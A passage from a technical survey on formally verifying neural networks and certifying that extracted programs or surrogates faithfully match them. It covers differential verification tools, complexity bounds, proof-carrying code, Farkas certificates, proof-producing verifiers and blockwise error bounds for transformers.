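Ranges lose the same kind of information inside a single network. *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (Vorobyov and Ilyushin, 2026) gives the example of y₁ = x₁ + x₂ and y₂ = x₁ − x₂, where both inputs lie between −1 and 1. Each y lies between −2 and 2, so interval arithmetic puts their sum between −4 and 4. But the sum is 2x₁, which lies between −2 and 2. These errors grow quickly with depth. In the paper's experiments, using plain intervals for some of the internal bounds moved the output bounds of a four-layer digit classifier by up to 6, and those of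 a six-layer one by nearly 800.

It is better to write each quantity in terms of shared unknowns. If e is an unknown between −1 and 1, the input above is 0.5 + 0.5e. ReLU(x) and the program's output are also 0.5 + 0.5e, so subtracting them gives 0. A set described this way is a *zonotope*. Linear layers and stable units transform zonotopes exactly. An unstable unit needs an extra unknown to cover the error of approximating it by a straight line. For instance, if z = e, ReLU(z) becomes 0.5e + 0.25 + 0.25e′, where e′ is new. An identical unit in a second network gets a different new unknown, e″, so the computed difference between the two units is 0.25e′ − 0.25e″. This can be anything from −0.5 to 0.5, although the true difference is 0.

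### Propagating the difference

Differential verification solves this problem by bounding the difference itself, layer by layer. Paulsen and colleagues introduced the idea in 2020 with a tool called ReluDiff, and improved on it the same year with NeuroDiff. Suppose two corresponding units receive x and y from the previous layer, with weights w and v and constants b and c. Then

(wx + b) − (vy + c) = w(x − y) + (w − v)y + (b − c).

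The old difference is multiplied by a weight, and the new terms are small if the two networks have similar weights. For example, suppose w = 2, v = 1.99, there are no constants, y is between 0 and 10, and x − y is between −0.05 and 0.05. The new difference is then between −0.1 and 0.2. Bounding the two sums separately would only show that it is between about −20 and 20.

This still works with ReLUs, because ReLU(x) − ReLU(y) always lies between 0 and x − y. For the two identical units above, the difference is 0 before the ReLU and therefore 0 after it.

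Teuber and colleagues combined this idea with zonotopes in VeryDiff, a tool published in 2025. It carries three zonotopes through the layers together, one for each network's values and one for the difference between them. If the final bound on the difference is above ε, VeryDiff cuts the input region in half and repeats the check on each half.

The tests compared networks with pruned copies. For collision-avoidance networks, VeryDiff proved 150 pairs ε-equivalent and found counterexamples for 153. The general-purpose verifier α,β-CROWN proved 121 pairs equivalent, and VeryDiff had a median speed-up of 15× on the problems that both tools solved. For networks that recognise handwritten digits, VeryDiff proved 352 equivalences and α,β-CROWN proved 175. Almost all of VeryDiff's advantage on the digit networks comes from tracking the difference, since it proved only 23 equivalences with that part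 switched off. VeryDiff was faster than NeuroDiff, with a median speed-up of 43× on the collision-avoidance networks and 4.5× on the digit networks.

VeryDiff is not as good at finding errors. On the digit networks it found 62 counterexamples, while α,β-CROWN, which has special techniques for attacking networks, found 110. A sensible validator would run an attack first and attempt a proof only if the attack fails.

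Tracking the difference between the networks doesn't help when they only have to pick the same class, because even a tiny difference can reverse two nearly equal scores. It does help when the comparison covers only inputs on which the original network is confident. For small networks that classify particle jets at CERN, VeryDiff proved 77 such equivalences and α,β-CROWN proved 18.

#### Splitting on differences

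Branch and bound can also work on differences. Fukuda, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Branch and Bound for Relational Verification of Neural Networks*, study the related question of whether a single network gives close outputs for close inputs. Their tool, SABRE, follows two runs of the network side by side. It splits on the sign of x − y, where x and y are a unit's values in the two runs, whereas an ordinary verifier splits on whether a unit is on or off.

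In 67 of 230 collision-avoidance problems, SABRE settled a question that bounds alone had left open. Two methods that split on individual units settled 12 and 9. On one set of image classifiers, SABRE settled fewer problems than the other two methods, 23 compared with 28 and 31. Fukuda and colleagues attribute this to the large number of unstable units in that network. SABRE can fail to reach an answer however long it runs, because knowing the sign of x − y does not make either ReLU linear.

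### When one side is a short program

All of these methods subtract the value of a unit in one network from that of its counterpart in the other. VeryDiff needs networks with the same number of layers, though it can pad a narrow layer with zeros. Teuber and colleagues warn that the speed-ups may shrink as the weights of the two networks differ more. An extracted program of a few lines has no layers or units, so these methods don't directly apply to comparing it with a network.

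Someone could compile the program into a ReLU network first. Bollig's first network is effectively a compiled version of the program that returns the larger input. Its units can be paired with those of the second network, but even the most natural pairing is poor. With inputs between 1 and 10, the differences are as follows:

| Unit in the compiled program | Unit in the source network | Largest difference |
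|---|---|---|
| ReLU(x₁ − x₂) | ReLU(1.03x₁ − 1.03x₂) | 0.27 |
| ReLU(x₂) | ReLU(−0.1x₁ + 1.13x₂) | 1.2 |
| ReLU(−x₂) | ReLU(0.33x₁ + 0.2x₂) | 5.3 |

The outputs still agree to within 0.063 because the final layer combines the units so that these differences cancel. Plain ranges would not capture the cancellation. Zonotopes do as long as the units are stable, but most units in a larger network or on a wider domain might not be. The term (w − v)y is no longer small, and bounds on the difference may be hardly better than separate bounds. The validator then has to fall back on the joint formula and let the solver work through the cases.

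A translator could preserve more of the similarity by working in small steps. Huang and colleagues' decompiler, for example, shortens its exact program partly by switching pieces off, a kind of pruning. A validator could in principle use differential methods to compare each version with the next, dividing ε among the steps. Replacing a group of units with a line of ordinary code would still require a joint formula, but a much smaller one.

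### How hard the question can be

In 2017, Katz and colleagues studied the basic problem for a single ReLU network, which is to decide whether some input and its output satisfy given linear conditions. This problem is NP-complete. A solution is easy to check because a list of which units are on reduces the network to a linear function, and linear programming can then quickly determine whether such an input exists. Finding the right list may take exponential time.

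Finding a violation of ε-equivalence between two ReLU networks is NP-complete too. Proving that no violation exists is therefore complete for coNP, the corresponding class for questions of the form "is there none?". Teuber and colleagues proved that the same holds when the networks must instead assign each input the same label. The problem is at least as hard if the comparison covers only inputs classified with high confidence.

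These results imply that some correct translations have no short proof of correctness in any format, unless NP and coNP are equal, which most researchers doubt. A wrong translation always has a short refutation, since an input on which it fails is enough.

The problem doesn't become easy when the program is short. Consider a logical formula with n clauses, each of which requires at least one of three terms to be true. A term is a variable or its negation. With 1 for true and 0 for false, a clause with terms q₁, q₂ and q₃ has the value

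1 − ReLU(1 − q₁ − q₂ − q₃),

which is 1 if any term is 1 and 0 if none is. Let S(x) be the sum of all the clause values, and let T(x) be the sum of the distances from each input to the nearest whole number, which ReLUs can also compute. For inputs between 0 and 1, define

N(x) = ReLU(S(x) − 3n·T(x) − (n − 1)).

If some assignment satisfies the formula, then S is n and T is 0 at that assignment, so N is 1. If no assignment does, S is at most n − 1 whenever the inputs are whole numbers. Inputs in between can't raise N above 0 either, because moving an input by some distance changes S by at most 3n times that distance, and the penalty for T cancels the gain, so N is 0 everywhere. Deciding whether "return 0" is a faithful translation of N, with ε = 0.5, is therefore as hard as deciding whether an arbitrary formula of this kind is unsatisfiable.

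#### Transformers

Transformers can be harder still, because they accept inputs of varying length. Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange (2024), in *Transformer Encoder Satisfiability*, ask whether a given transformer encoder, a type of transformer that reads a whole sequence and here gives a verdict on it, accepts any input at all. This amounts to asking whether the program "reject everything" is a faithful translation. The answer depends on the setting:

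| Input length | Arithmetic | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Unlimited | Exact | Undecidable |
| Unlimited | Precision grows with the logarithm of the length | Undecidable |
| Unlimited | Fixed number of bits | Decidable, but NEXPTIME-hard |
| At most n | Any computable kind | Decidable. NP-complete relative to n, NEXPTIME-complete relative to the number of digits in n |

Undecidable means that no algorithm gives the right answer for every encoder of the kind in question. NEXPTIME is the class of problems whose solutions can take exponential time just to check. The undecidability results depend on encoders having fairly expressive position information and attention only to the highest-scoring positions. They don't rule out tools that succeed on many encoders and return no answer on others.

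In *Transformers are Inherently Succinct*, Bergsträßer, Cotterell and Lin (2025) study transformers in which each attention head picks a single position and may be restricted to earlier or later ones. Deciding whether two of them are equivalent is EXPSPACE-complete, so under standard assumptions it takes doubly exponential time in the worst case. The problem is this hard because a small transformer of this type can count up to a doubly exponential number. The shortest input it accepts can be that long, and testing it on shorter inputs would not reveal that a program that rejects everything is a wrong translation.

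The same fact limits what a translator can write. For some of these transformers, the smallest equivalent finite automaton is doubly exponentially larger than the transformer. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) has a similar problem with automata that assign weights to strings. Its method needs matrices whose size grows as the vocabulary size raised to the power 2θ, where θ is the length at which it truncates strings. For GPT-2's vocabulary and θ = 2, this power is about 6 × 10¹⁸.

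A deployed language model accepts a limited number of tokens, so the bottom row of the table applies to it, but there are too many possible prompts to search them all.

### What solvers manage in practice

Worst-case results say little about how long one particular check will take. In one of their experiments, Fukuda and colleagues let different shares of the input values vary and counted the unstable ReLUs in the two runs together, out of 2,068:

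| Share of inputs that vary | Unstable ReLUs (average) | Problems that SABRE solved, out of 45 | Subproblems per solved problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12.5% | 17 | 41 | 17 |
| 25% | 36 | 40 | 39 |
| 50% | 83 | 35 | 78 |
| 100% | 406 | 24 | 76 |

With 406 unstable ReLUs, there are 2⁴⁰⁶ combinations of on and off, or about 10¹²². The problems that SABRE solved took only 76 subproblems on average, because good bounds settle almost all of the combinations at once. But the number of solved problems fell steadily as the number of unstable ReLUs rose. The main experiments covered 817 problems, with time limits between seven minutes and two hours. Bounds alone settled 115 of them, SABRE settled another 204, and the remaining 498 went unanswered.

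The size of a network is therefore a poor guide to how hard it is to check. The largest recent figures are for bounding the output of one network over a small region. Vorobyov and Ilyushin did this for a network with one hidden layer of 262,144 ReLUs and about a billion weights, splitting the work between two graphics processors. They also obtained a complete proof for a ResNet, a deep image classifier, with 100 classes. During branch and bound, the numbers describing each unit's approximation used more memory than the weights.

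*NNV3* (Tumlin, Sasaki and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that can verify a network whose weights are uncertain, which comes closer to comparing two networks. One test network had 2,304 ReLUs in five hidden layers. The tool proved that 69 of 100 digit images keep their class if the weights of one layer change by up to 0.2% of that layer's range, about the rounding error of 8-bit weights. The best earlier method proved this for 13. For networks too large for exact analysis, NNV3 uses sampling, so its guarantees are statistical.

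Comparisons between two different networks have used smaller networks. VeryDiff's largest tests used networks with three hidden layers of 1,024 ReLUs, and input regions that covered small changes to an image. When the region covered a large part of the input space, as with the particle-jet networks, the networks had at most 160 ReLUs, and most of the pairs were not equivalent.

| Tool or method | What it compares or bounds | Size of network |
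|---|---|---|
| VeryDiff (Teuber and colleagues) | A network and its pruned copy | Up to 3,072 ReLUs |
| SABRE (Fukuda and colleagues) | Two runs of one network | 305 to 9,518 neurons |
| NNV3 (Tumlin and colleagues) | A network and versions with slightly different weights | 2,304 ReLUs in one test |
| Bounds on two processors (Vorobyov and Ilyushin) | The outputs of one network | 262,144 ReLUs in one layer |

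None of these results compares a network with a short program, but the networks that learned translators have decompiled well are also small. Astra's Breakout network has 815 non-zero weights, well within the sizes above. A solver could probably replace testing on 49,189 states with a proof, if somebody described the possible boards with inequalities.

### What each check requires

As with compilers, the validator needs an exact semantics for both the network and the program, in a form its solver can handle. The solver can handle sums, comparisons, branches and loops with a fixed number of passes. Programs that call an exponential function or contain a loop with no limit on its length need a different method. Restricting the translator's output language in advance is easier than extending the solver afterwards.

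The domain affects how hard a check is as well as what it means. If the inputs to Bollig's second network can range from −10 to 10 instead of from 1 to 10, all three units become unstable. Including irrelevant inputs in the domain can therefore make an easy check hard.

The choice of relation similarly affects how much computation the check takes. In the spike example, the first linear approximation proves agreement to within 420, but a proof for ε = 1 requires a split. The closer ε is to the true largest difference, the tighter the bounds have to be. If the theorem about the program has a wide margin, the user can accept a larger ε, and the check takes less computation.

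Internal correspondences can reduce the work far more. Suppose a network has 40 unstable units in four blocks of ten. A single check of the whole network may have to consider 2⁴⁰ combinations, or about a trillion. If the translator states what each block computes, for example that a certain sum of activations is within 0.01 of the program's variable `carry`, the validator can check the blocks one at a time. Each block has 2¹⁰ combinations, for a total of 4,096. Like a compiler's hints, these statements can come from an untrusted source. However, each block's statement must hold for every value that the previous statement allows, including values the real network never produces, so a loose statement can make the next block impossible to verify.

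Finally, the check needs a limit on the number of unstable units. One fast pass of bounds through the network counts them before any search begins. At a thousand linear problems a second, working through every combination of 30 unstable units would take about 12 days, and 50 would take more than 30,000 years. SABRE's results show that good bounds often make the search much shorter, but not reliably. If the count exceeds the limit, the validator can request a smaller domain, a looser tolerance or more correspondences from the translator before attempting a proof.

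## Certifying compilers and proof-carrying code

The validators described so far must find their own proof that a network and a program agree, and the search can take exponential time. Someone who receives a translation can avoid this search by requiring the supplier to send a *certificate*, which is data that lets a small checker confirm a claim without repeating the search. Compiler researchers developed this approach in the 1990s for people who wanted to run code from sources they didn't trust.

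### Proof-carrying code

Some programs run faster if part of their code runs inside the core of the operating system, but a mistake there can corrupt the whole machine. In *Safe Kernel Extensions Without Run-Time Checking*, Necula and Lee (1996) proposed that the producer of such code attach a proof that it is safe, and called the result proof-carrying code.

The consumer, here the operating system, first publishes a safety policy. The policy defines when each instruction is allowed, what the consumer guarantees when the code starts, and which rules of logic a proof may use. When code arrives, the consumer works backwards through its instructions to derive a verification condition, a formula that, if true, guarantees the code never breaks the policy. The consumer then checks that the producer's proof is a valid proof of exactly that formula. If it is, the code can run without further checks.

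Necula and Lee give the example of a table in which each entry has a tag at address r and a data word at address r + 8. A user's code may read both, but may write to the data word only if the tag is not 0. A simplified version of their program has three steps:

1. Load the tag from r.
2. If the tag is 0, stop.
3. Write to r + 8.

We work backward from step 3, which requires r + 8 to be writable. Step 2 limits this requirement to cases where the tag is not 0, and step 1 requires r to be readable. The verification condition is therefore that the operating system's guarantees imply that r is readable and that r + 8 is writable if the tag is not 0. The guarantees include both facts, so the proof is trivial. Without step 2, r + 8 would have to be writable whatever the tag. The guarantees don't imply this, so no valid proof would exist.

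Necula (1997) explains in *Proof-Carrying Code* that the producer and the consumer both compute the verification condition, the producer in order to prove it and the consumer to make sure that the proof is about the code that arrived. If an attacker changes the code, the condition will usually change too, and the old proof will no longer fit. If the attacker changes both the code and the proof and the check still succeeds, the new code is also safe. The consumer therefore doesn't need to know who wrote the code. If the consumer likewise derived the statement to be proved from a network's weights, a valid proof about the wrong function would not pass as a guarantee about the network.

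Necula and Lee tested the idea on packet filters, small programs that decide whether an application should receive each piece of network traffic. They wrote four filters by hand, each 8 to 47 instructions long. Code and proof together took up 385 to 1,024 bytes, and checking took 0.8 to 2.4 milliseconds. Finding a proof took 5 to 10 seconds, thousands of times as long. The checker was about five pages of C.

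The filters ran about ten times as fast as filters for the standard interpreter, which checks every memory access at run time, and about 25% faster than machine code with such checks inserted. For the filter that selects traffic to one port, the faster running time made up for the time spent checking the proof after 1,200 packets compared with the interpreter, and after 28,000 compared with the inserted checks. The researchers' network carried about 1,000 packets a second, so this took about one second in the first case and half a minute in the second.

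### A compiler that proves its output safe

Writing machine code and proofs by hand is impractical for larger programs. *The Design and Implementation of a Certifying Compiler* (Necula and Lee, 1998) addresses this with Touchstone, which compiles a safe subset of C and produces a proof for each program. The proof shows that the code is type-safe and memory-safe, meaning it never treats one kind of data as another or accesses memory it shouldn't.

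One of their examples adds up the elements of an array. In a safe language, every access to element i requires a test that i is at least 0 and less than the length of the array. Touchstone removes the test because i starts at 0 and only grows, and the loop already stops when i reaches the length. The machine code is faster, but a checker can no longer verify directly that it is safe. Touchstone therefore records the hint i ≥ 0 at the start of the loop. The verification condition requires that the hint is true on entry and stays true after each pass, and that the access is safe whenever the hint is true and i is less than the length. As with the relations that a validator uses for loops, a false hint can only make the proof fail.

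Touchstone's prover can find these proofs automatically because it only has to re-establish facts that the compiler had derived before removing the test. A learned translator that had traced a network's computation could likewise record the facts that justify its translation. If it had instead guessed a familiar program, it would have no such facts to record, and the prover would have to find a proof without them.

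Across eight test programs, the proofs were on average 2.5 times the size of the machine code, and the hints were 30% of its size. The machine code ran about 10% faster than code from GCC and about 12% slower than code from the manufacturer's own compiler. The trusted base contains the proof checker and the program that derives verification conditions, but not the compiler or the prover.

That second program must encode what every machine instruction does, and it relies on typing rules that somebody has to get right. In 2001 Andrew Appel proposed *foundational* proof-carrying code, which removes both from the trusted base. The consumer defines the machine's instructions and the meaning of "safe" in ordinary logic, and the producer proves safety directly from those definitions. The producer must prove any typing rule before using it. The proofs are longer and harder to write, but only the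 definitions and a general-purpose proof checker need to be right. For a simple network, the definitions would be short, since they cover only multiplication, addition and ReLU.

### Safe code that does the wrong thing

Touchstone's proofs show that the machine code is type-safe and memory-safe, but not that it does what the source program does. If the compiler turned the summing program into code that skips the first element or always returns 0, the certifier would accept it, because that code would still be safe. A packet filter that rejects all traffic would pass for the same reason.

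Necula and Lee chose this weaker property because full equivalence is harder to check. They report that the vast majority of their compiler's bugs made it produce unsafe code for at least one test program, so the safety check was also good at finding bugs. The check would probably be much worse at finding a learned translator's mistakes. A compiler that mixes up two registers tends to produce code that reads the wrong memory, whereas a translator that gets a network wrong tends to produce a well-formed program that computes something else. Roughly 18% of the programs from Thurnherr and Riesen's decompiler were of this kind.

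There are two proofs that the supplier of an extracted program could offer. A *proof about the weights* establishes the property that the user cares about for the network itself:

if P(x) holds, then Q(N(x)) holds, for every x in D.

A *proof of agreement* establishes that the program M is ε-equivalent to the network on D, and the user then proves theorems about M. For example, a user may want to know that the output of Bollig's second network never exceeds 10.1 when both inputs are between 1 and 10. A proof about the weights can show this directly, and it would remain valid even if the supplier's program always returned 0. Alternatively, the user can rely on a proof that the network's output is within 0.063 of the larger input, and therefore at most 10.063.

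If the user needs only one property and knows it in advance, proving it about the weights is more direct, and the extracted program is useful only as a source of ideas for the proof. Proving that the program agrees with the network is worth the extra work if the user wants to prove many properties, expects to add more later, or wants a program that people can read and rely on.

### Inside a network certificate

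Both proofs can have the same form. Each shows that no input satisfies the formula an SMT solver would receive, which includes the negation of the claim. The certificate is a tree of cases, as in branch and bound. Each branching splits on whether one ReLU is on or off, and the linear inequalities at each leaf have no common solution.

The smallest example has one unit, y = ReLU(x), and the claim that y is greater than 1 whenever x is at least 2. An exception would need x ≥ 2 and y ≤ 1. If the unit is on, then y = x, which gives three inequalities:

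x − y ≤ 0

y ≤ 1

−x ≤ −2

Adding them gives 0 ≤ −1, which is false, so there is no exception with the unit on. If the unit is off, then x ≤ 0, and adding −x ≤ −2 gives 0 ≤ −2, which is also false. The two leaves together prove the claim.

In general, each inequality has to be multiplied by a suitable non-negative number before the variables cancel. The list of multipliers is a *Farkas certificate*, named after Gyula Farkas, whose lemma guarantees that one exists whenever a set of inequalities like these has no solution. Finding the multipliers requires linear programming, but checking them requires only multiplication and addition.

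A leaf in a proof of agreement looks much the same. For Bollig's second network and the program that returns the larger input, the difference N − M is 0.07 − 0.0057x₁ − 0.0019x₂ when x₁ ≥ x₂. If it could reach 0.063 with both inputs at least 1, these inequalities would all hold:

| Inequality | Multiplier |
|---|---|
| 0.0057x₁ + 0.0019x₂ ≤ 0.007 | 1 |
| −x₁ ≤ −1 | 0.0057 |
| −x₂ ≤ −1 | 0.0019 |

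Multiplying and adding gives 0 ≤ −0.0006. Three similar leaves cover x₁ < x₂ and the case where the program's output is too high instead of too low. The complete certificate therefore has four leaves and about a dozen numbers.

The checker also has to confirm that the formula at the root matches the weights and the claim, and that every branching covers both states of its ReLU. Solvers usually take shortcuts, such as inferring that a ReLU's input is at most 5 because its output is at most 5. Farkas multipliers alone can't justify this step, because it depends on the shape of the ReLU, so the checker needs a short list of permitted rules.

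### Verifiers that produce proofs

Isac, Barrett and colleagues (2022), in *Neural Network Verification with Proof Production*, added certificates of this kind to Marabou, an established network verifier. They ran it on 180 questions about collision-avoidance networks, and in 113 cases Marabou reported that no violation exists. The checker rejected 77 of the more than 1.46 million leaves in the certificates for those cases, probably because of rounding errors in Marabou's arithmetic. An SMT solver with more reliable arithmetic then checked each of the 77 in under 20 seconds and confirmed Marabou's conclusion every time.

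Producing the proofs added 5.7% to Marabou's running time on average. But the team had to switch off features that could not yet produce proofs, and *Marabou 2.0* (2024) reports that proof production still worked with only some of the tool's features. A user who wants a certificate may therefore have to accept a slower search.

The greater difficulty is size. *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* (2025) notes that the size of Marabou's proofs depends heavily on the number of branchings. Isac, Refaeli and colleagues (2025), in *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification*, measured the proofs and developed ways to trim them. The table counts lists of multipliers, with one list for each leaf and each intermediate bound:

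| Networks | ReLUs | Lists per proof, before and after trimming | Checking time, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety certificates for control systems | 65–198 | 163,592 → 51,284 | 14 s → 3 s |
| Collision avoidance | 300 | 302,021 → 52,890 | 66 s → 8 s |
| Digit recognition | 1,750 | 49,202 → 8,820 | 1,633 s → 266 s |

Each list has one entry per equation, so a network with 300 ReLUs needs about 600 entries per list, though many may be zero. Without trimming, 57 of the 180 collision-avoidance problems ran out of memory at 16 GB. The simplest form of trimming, which only drops intermediate bounds that no later step uses, prevented all of these memory failures and raised the number of solved problems from 123 to 151. The other 29 reached the five-hour time limit.

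Checking a proof can take longer than it did for packet filters. For the digit networks, checking an untrimmed proof took 1,633 seconds, while the original verification took 1,278.

More aggressive trimming uses the slack at each leaf. In the example with one ReLU, the inequalities added up to the contradiction 0 ≤ −1. If the weaker y ≤ 1.5 replaced y ≤ 1, they would add up to 0 ≤ −0.5, which is still false. The proof could therefore omit any steps the solver took to tighten the bound from 1.5 to 1. In a proof of agreement, a larger ε adds slack at every leaf.

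### Proving the checker or the verifier correct

A certificate checker can have bugs too. *A Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification in Imandra* (2024) describes a checker for Marabou's certificates. The checker is written in Imandra, a system for running programs and proving theorems about them. The paper's central theorem is that whenever the checker finds a contradiction from a list of multipliers, the corresponding question about the network has no solution.

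Researchers can also prove parts of the verifier itself correct, much as CompCert's developers did for a compiler. *Proving Termination and Correctness of the Partitioning Engine in the VERAPAK Neural Network Verifier* (Davis, Sha and colleagues, 2026) proves that the part of a verifier that cuts a region of inputs into smaller boxes does so correctly and always finishes. The proof assumes that the external tools that analyse each box are sound, and it covers a model that uses exact real numbers. The Python code that runs uses rounded arithmetic, and the team could only test it against the model. With a certificate, the Python code wouldn't need to be correct, because the checker checks only the result.

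#### TorchLean

*TORCHLEAN* (George, Cruden and colleagues, 2026) presents a library for defining, training and verifying neural networks inside Lean. A network's definition in Lean fixes its meaning, so a theorem about the network and a calculation of its outputs refer to the same object. External solvers can supply bounds, but a bound counts as checked only after Lean has replayed the calculation.

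On 30 problems about a digit classifier, the best methods that ran entirely in Lean proved safety in 6. An external method found bounds that would prove it in 13. The additional cases remain unproved until Lean checks their bounds, so for now users have to choose between the stronger result and the more trustworthy one.

Even the six checked results depend on more than Lean's kernel. The replay used Lean's built-in floating-point numbers, whose behaviour the kernel cannot verify. TorchLean also contains a model of 32-bit arithmetic that supports proofs in Lean, but one step in designing a controller took 1,212 seconds with this model, compared with about 0.015 seconds in Python. If a network runs on a graphics processor, TorchLean explicitly assumes that the processor's computations match the Lean definitions.

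### What a machine-checked proof leaves unproved

*LARK* (Zhang, Nie and colleagues, 2026) is unusually explicit about such assumptions. LARK checks GPU kernels, the small programs that carry out a network's operations on a graphics processor. Language models now write many of these kernels, faster than people can review them. LARK uses fixed, conventional code to convert each kernel into Lean. AI agents then write a proof that the kernel computes the same function as a reference version in PyTorch, and Lean checks the proof.

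With Claude Opus 5.5 as the prover, LARK certified all five of the more complex programs in a benchmark. It also certified nine of ten programs adapted from widely used software. The tenth contained a race, in which one thread reads a memory cell while another may be writing to it. The program discards the value it reads, so no test of its outputs could have revealed the race. LARK also rejected all 42 faulty programs made by adding a single error to a correct program.

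These proofs still rest on several premises:

| Premise | Reason to believe it |
|---|---|
| The Lean model of the GPU matches real hardware | The team compared each operation with a GPU on random inputs |
| If threads don't interfere with one another, running them in turn gives the same result as running them at once | A known theorem about parallel programs, which the team did not prove in Lean |
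| The Lean version of the PyTorch reference is accurate | An AI agent wrote it, and the team tested it |
| The description of the inputs, memory layout and launch settings is right | LARK prints it for people to read |
| Lean is sound | General experience with Lean |

Lean proves for each program that its threads don't interfere, so the theorem doesn't assume it. The theorem does assume exact arithmetic, and rounding is checked by tests instead. It also doesn't rule out writes outside the memory the program was given, because the model's memory is unlimited.

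Nine of the ten adapted programs also differ in meaning from the originals, for instance because LARK treats a 64-bit index as a 32-bit one. The team lists these differences, but each theorem is about the altered program. A user who wants a guarantee about the original has the same problem as someone with a proof about an extracted program.

One of the premises in the table concerns the Lean version of the PyTorch reference, which an AI agent had to write and which no proof covers. This premise would be easier to remove in a certificate for a network's weights, because conventional code can turn a file of weights into a formal model without relying on an AI.

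### Hints from an untrusted translator

LARK's agents also supply hints, much like Touchstone's loop conditions. Before attempting the main proof, an agent divides the GPU program into segments and proves in Lean that the segmented version is equivalent to the original. For one complex program, a direct proof used 29% more input tokens than segmentation and proof combined, because the agent had to prove the same facts about a loop repeatedly.

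A translator of weights could supply the internal correspondences discussed earlier in the same way. Let hₖ be the network's values after layer k and vₖ the program's variables after step k. If the translator proposes a relation Rₖ for each layer, the checker needs a proof, for each k, that

if Rₖ₋₁ holds between hₖ₋₁ and vₖ₋₁, then Rₖ holds between hₖ and vₖ.

It also needs proofs that the first relation holds for every input in the domain, and that the last one implies ε-equivalence. The translator might also suggest which ReLUs to branch on, or supply bounds for each unit. It can supply anything except the statement to be proved, which the checker has to derive from the weights, the program and the user's choice of D and ε.

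A good hint can shorten a certificate enormously. Suppose a network has 30 inputs between −1 and 1 and computes

N(x) = [ReLU(x₁) − ReLU(−x₁)] + … + [ReLU(x₃₀) − ReLU(−x₃₀)].

Each bracket equals its input, so the program "add up the inputs" is an exact translation. Let ε be 0.1. If a leaf does not fix the sign of some input, the usual linear approximation allows that bracket to be wrong by up to 0.5, and the inequalities are consistent. Every leaf must therefore fix all 30 signs, so the tree needs at least 2³⁰ leaves, about a billion.

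Suppose the translator adds the hint that each bracket equals its input. Proving this for one bracket takes four leaves, since the input can have either sign and the bracket could be too high or too low. All the brackets together take 120 leaves, and combining the results takes two more. The hint doesn't change the claim or what the checker accepts as a proof.

### What stronger provers can change

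An AI prover could well discover that hint, and better provers will find many proofs that current solvers miss. But the claim and the proof format determine the length of the shortest proof, so a more capable prover can't reduce it. In the example with 30 inputs, any prover would need a tree with at least 2³⁰ leaves unless the format allowed the hint.

In practice, provers can improve a lot before they reach this limit. Marabou's proofs have been trimmed by up to 82%, so they are far from the shortest possible. A prover can also use a richer format such as Lean, which allows general lemmas, induction and arguments from symmetry. The shortest Lean proof of a claim may therefore be far shorter than the smallest tree of ReLU cases.

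However, the shortest Lean proof of a given claim also has a fixed length, and because ε-equivalence is coNP-complete, some true claims probably have no short proof. If the shortest proof of a claim had 10¹⁵ steps, a checker that handled a million steps a second would need about 30 years to check it, no matter who found it. Nobody knows how many networks of practical interest lead to claims with such long proofs.

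When a proof is too long, the remaining option is to change the claim. The user can accept a larger ε, choose a smaller domain, ask for a somewhat less readable program that follows the network's structure more closely, or ask for a different network trained to have fewer unstable units. AI can help with all of these, but each replaces the original claim with one that is easier to prove.

### What each arrangement has to trust

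Every arrangement requires a correct specification and domain, and a formal model that matches the deployed network. The table lists what else has to be correct for each one, and which parts could be wrong without making an accepted guarantee false. The first four also need a proof about the extracted program, so they depend on a sound proof checker and a correct definition of the program's language.

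| Arrangement | What else must be correct | What can be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Unchecked translation | The learned translator | The AI that searched for the proof |
| Translation checked by an ordinary validator | The validator and its solver | The translator |
| Translation checked by a validator that someone has proved correct | The definition of the network's operations, and the checker that confirmed the validator's proof | The translator and its hints |
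| Certificate of agreement | The certificate checker, and the code that turns the weights and the program into a formula | The translator, its hints and the solver |
| Certificate about the weights | The certificate checker, and the code that turns the weights and the property into a formula | The translator, the extracted program and the solver |
| Foundational proof about the weights | The proof assistant's kernel, and the definition of the network's operations | The translator, the extracted program, the solver and the code that builds formulas |

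## Faithful translations of transformers, by block and by circuit

The neural network certificates described so far cover at most a few thousand ReLUs. GPT-2 small, one of the smallest language models that researchers study, has about 124 million weights. Its attention heads also use exponentials and multiply unknown quantities, which most solvers handle badly. Researchers have therefore tried to divide transformers into pieces small enough to check. They can cut a transformer into *blocks*, the groups of attention heads and feed-forward networks that it runs one after another. They can also look for a *circuit*, a small set of components, often from several blocks, that together perform one task.

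*How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) describes the *residual stream* as a shared channel through which the components communicate. The stream starts out holding the input tokens, and each attention head or feed-forward network reads from it and adds its output back in. A block is clearly bounded by the stream's contents before and after it, but a circuit has no such boundary because any component can influence any later one.

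### Checking one block at a time

*BlockCert* (Andric, 2025) pairs each block of a transformer with a substitute, called a surrogate, that a small interpreter can run. Each surrogate comes with a file of error measurements and hashes of its weights. A checker can rerun the measurements, and can compare the hashes to confirm that nobody has changed the weights.

#### How the errors add up

Suppose a network applies blocks B₀, B₁, …, Bₙ₋₁ in turn, and a second model applies the surrogates S₀, S₁, …, Sₙ₋₁. Write ‖v‖ for the length of a vector v. Two numbers describe each pair. The error εᵢ limits how far the surrogate is from the block on the same input:

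‖Sᵢ(x) − Bᵢ(x)‖ ≤ εᵢ.

The *Lipschitz constant* Lᵢ limits how much the surrogate can enlarge the distance between two inputs:

‖Sᵢ(y) − Sᵢ(x)‖ ≤ Lᵢ‖y − x‖.

Let x be the vector that enters block i in the network, y the vector that enters surrogate i in the second model, and dᵢ the distance between them. After this step the distance is

dᵢ₊₁ = ‖Sᵢ(y) − Bᵢ(x)‖ ≤ ‖Sᵢ(y) − Sᵢ(x)‖ + ‖Sᵢ(x) − Bᵢ(x)‖ ≤ Lᵢdᵢ + εᵢ.

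Both models start from the same input, so d₀ = 0. For three blocks, applying the rule repeatedly gives

d₃ ≤ L₂L₁ε₀ + L₂ε₁ + ε₂.

In general, each block's error is multiplied by the constants of all later blocks, and the bound is the sum of these products. Andric proved this theorem in Lean.

The constants matter far more than the errors. Take 32 blocks, each with an error of 10⁻⁶:

| Lipschitz constant of every block | Bound on the final error |
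|---|---|
| 1 | 0.000032 |
| 1.5 | 0.86 |
| 2 | About 4,300 |

A constant of 1 is hard for a transformer to achieve, because each block adds something to its input and so enlarges differences between inputs unless the additions cancel part of them.

#### What BlockCert measured

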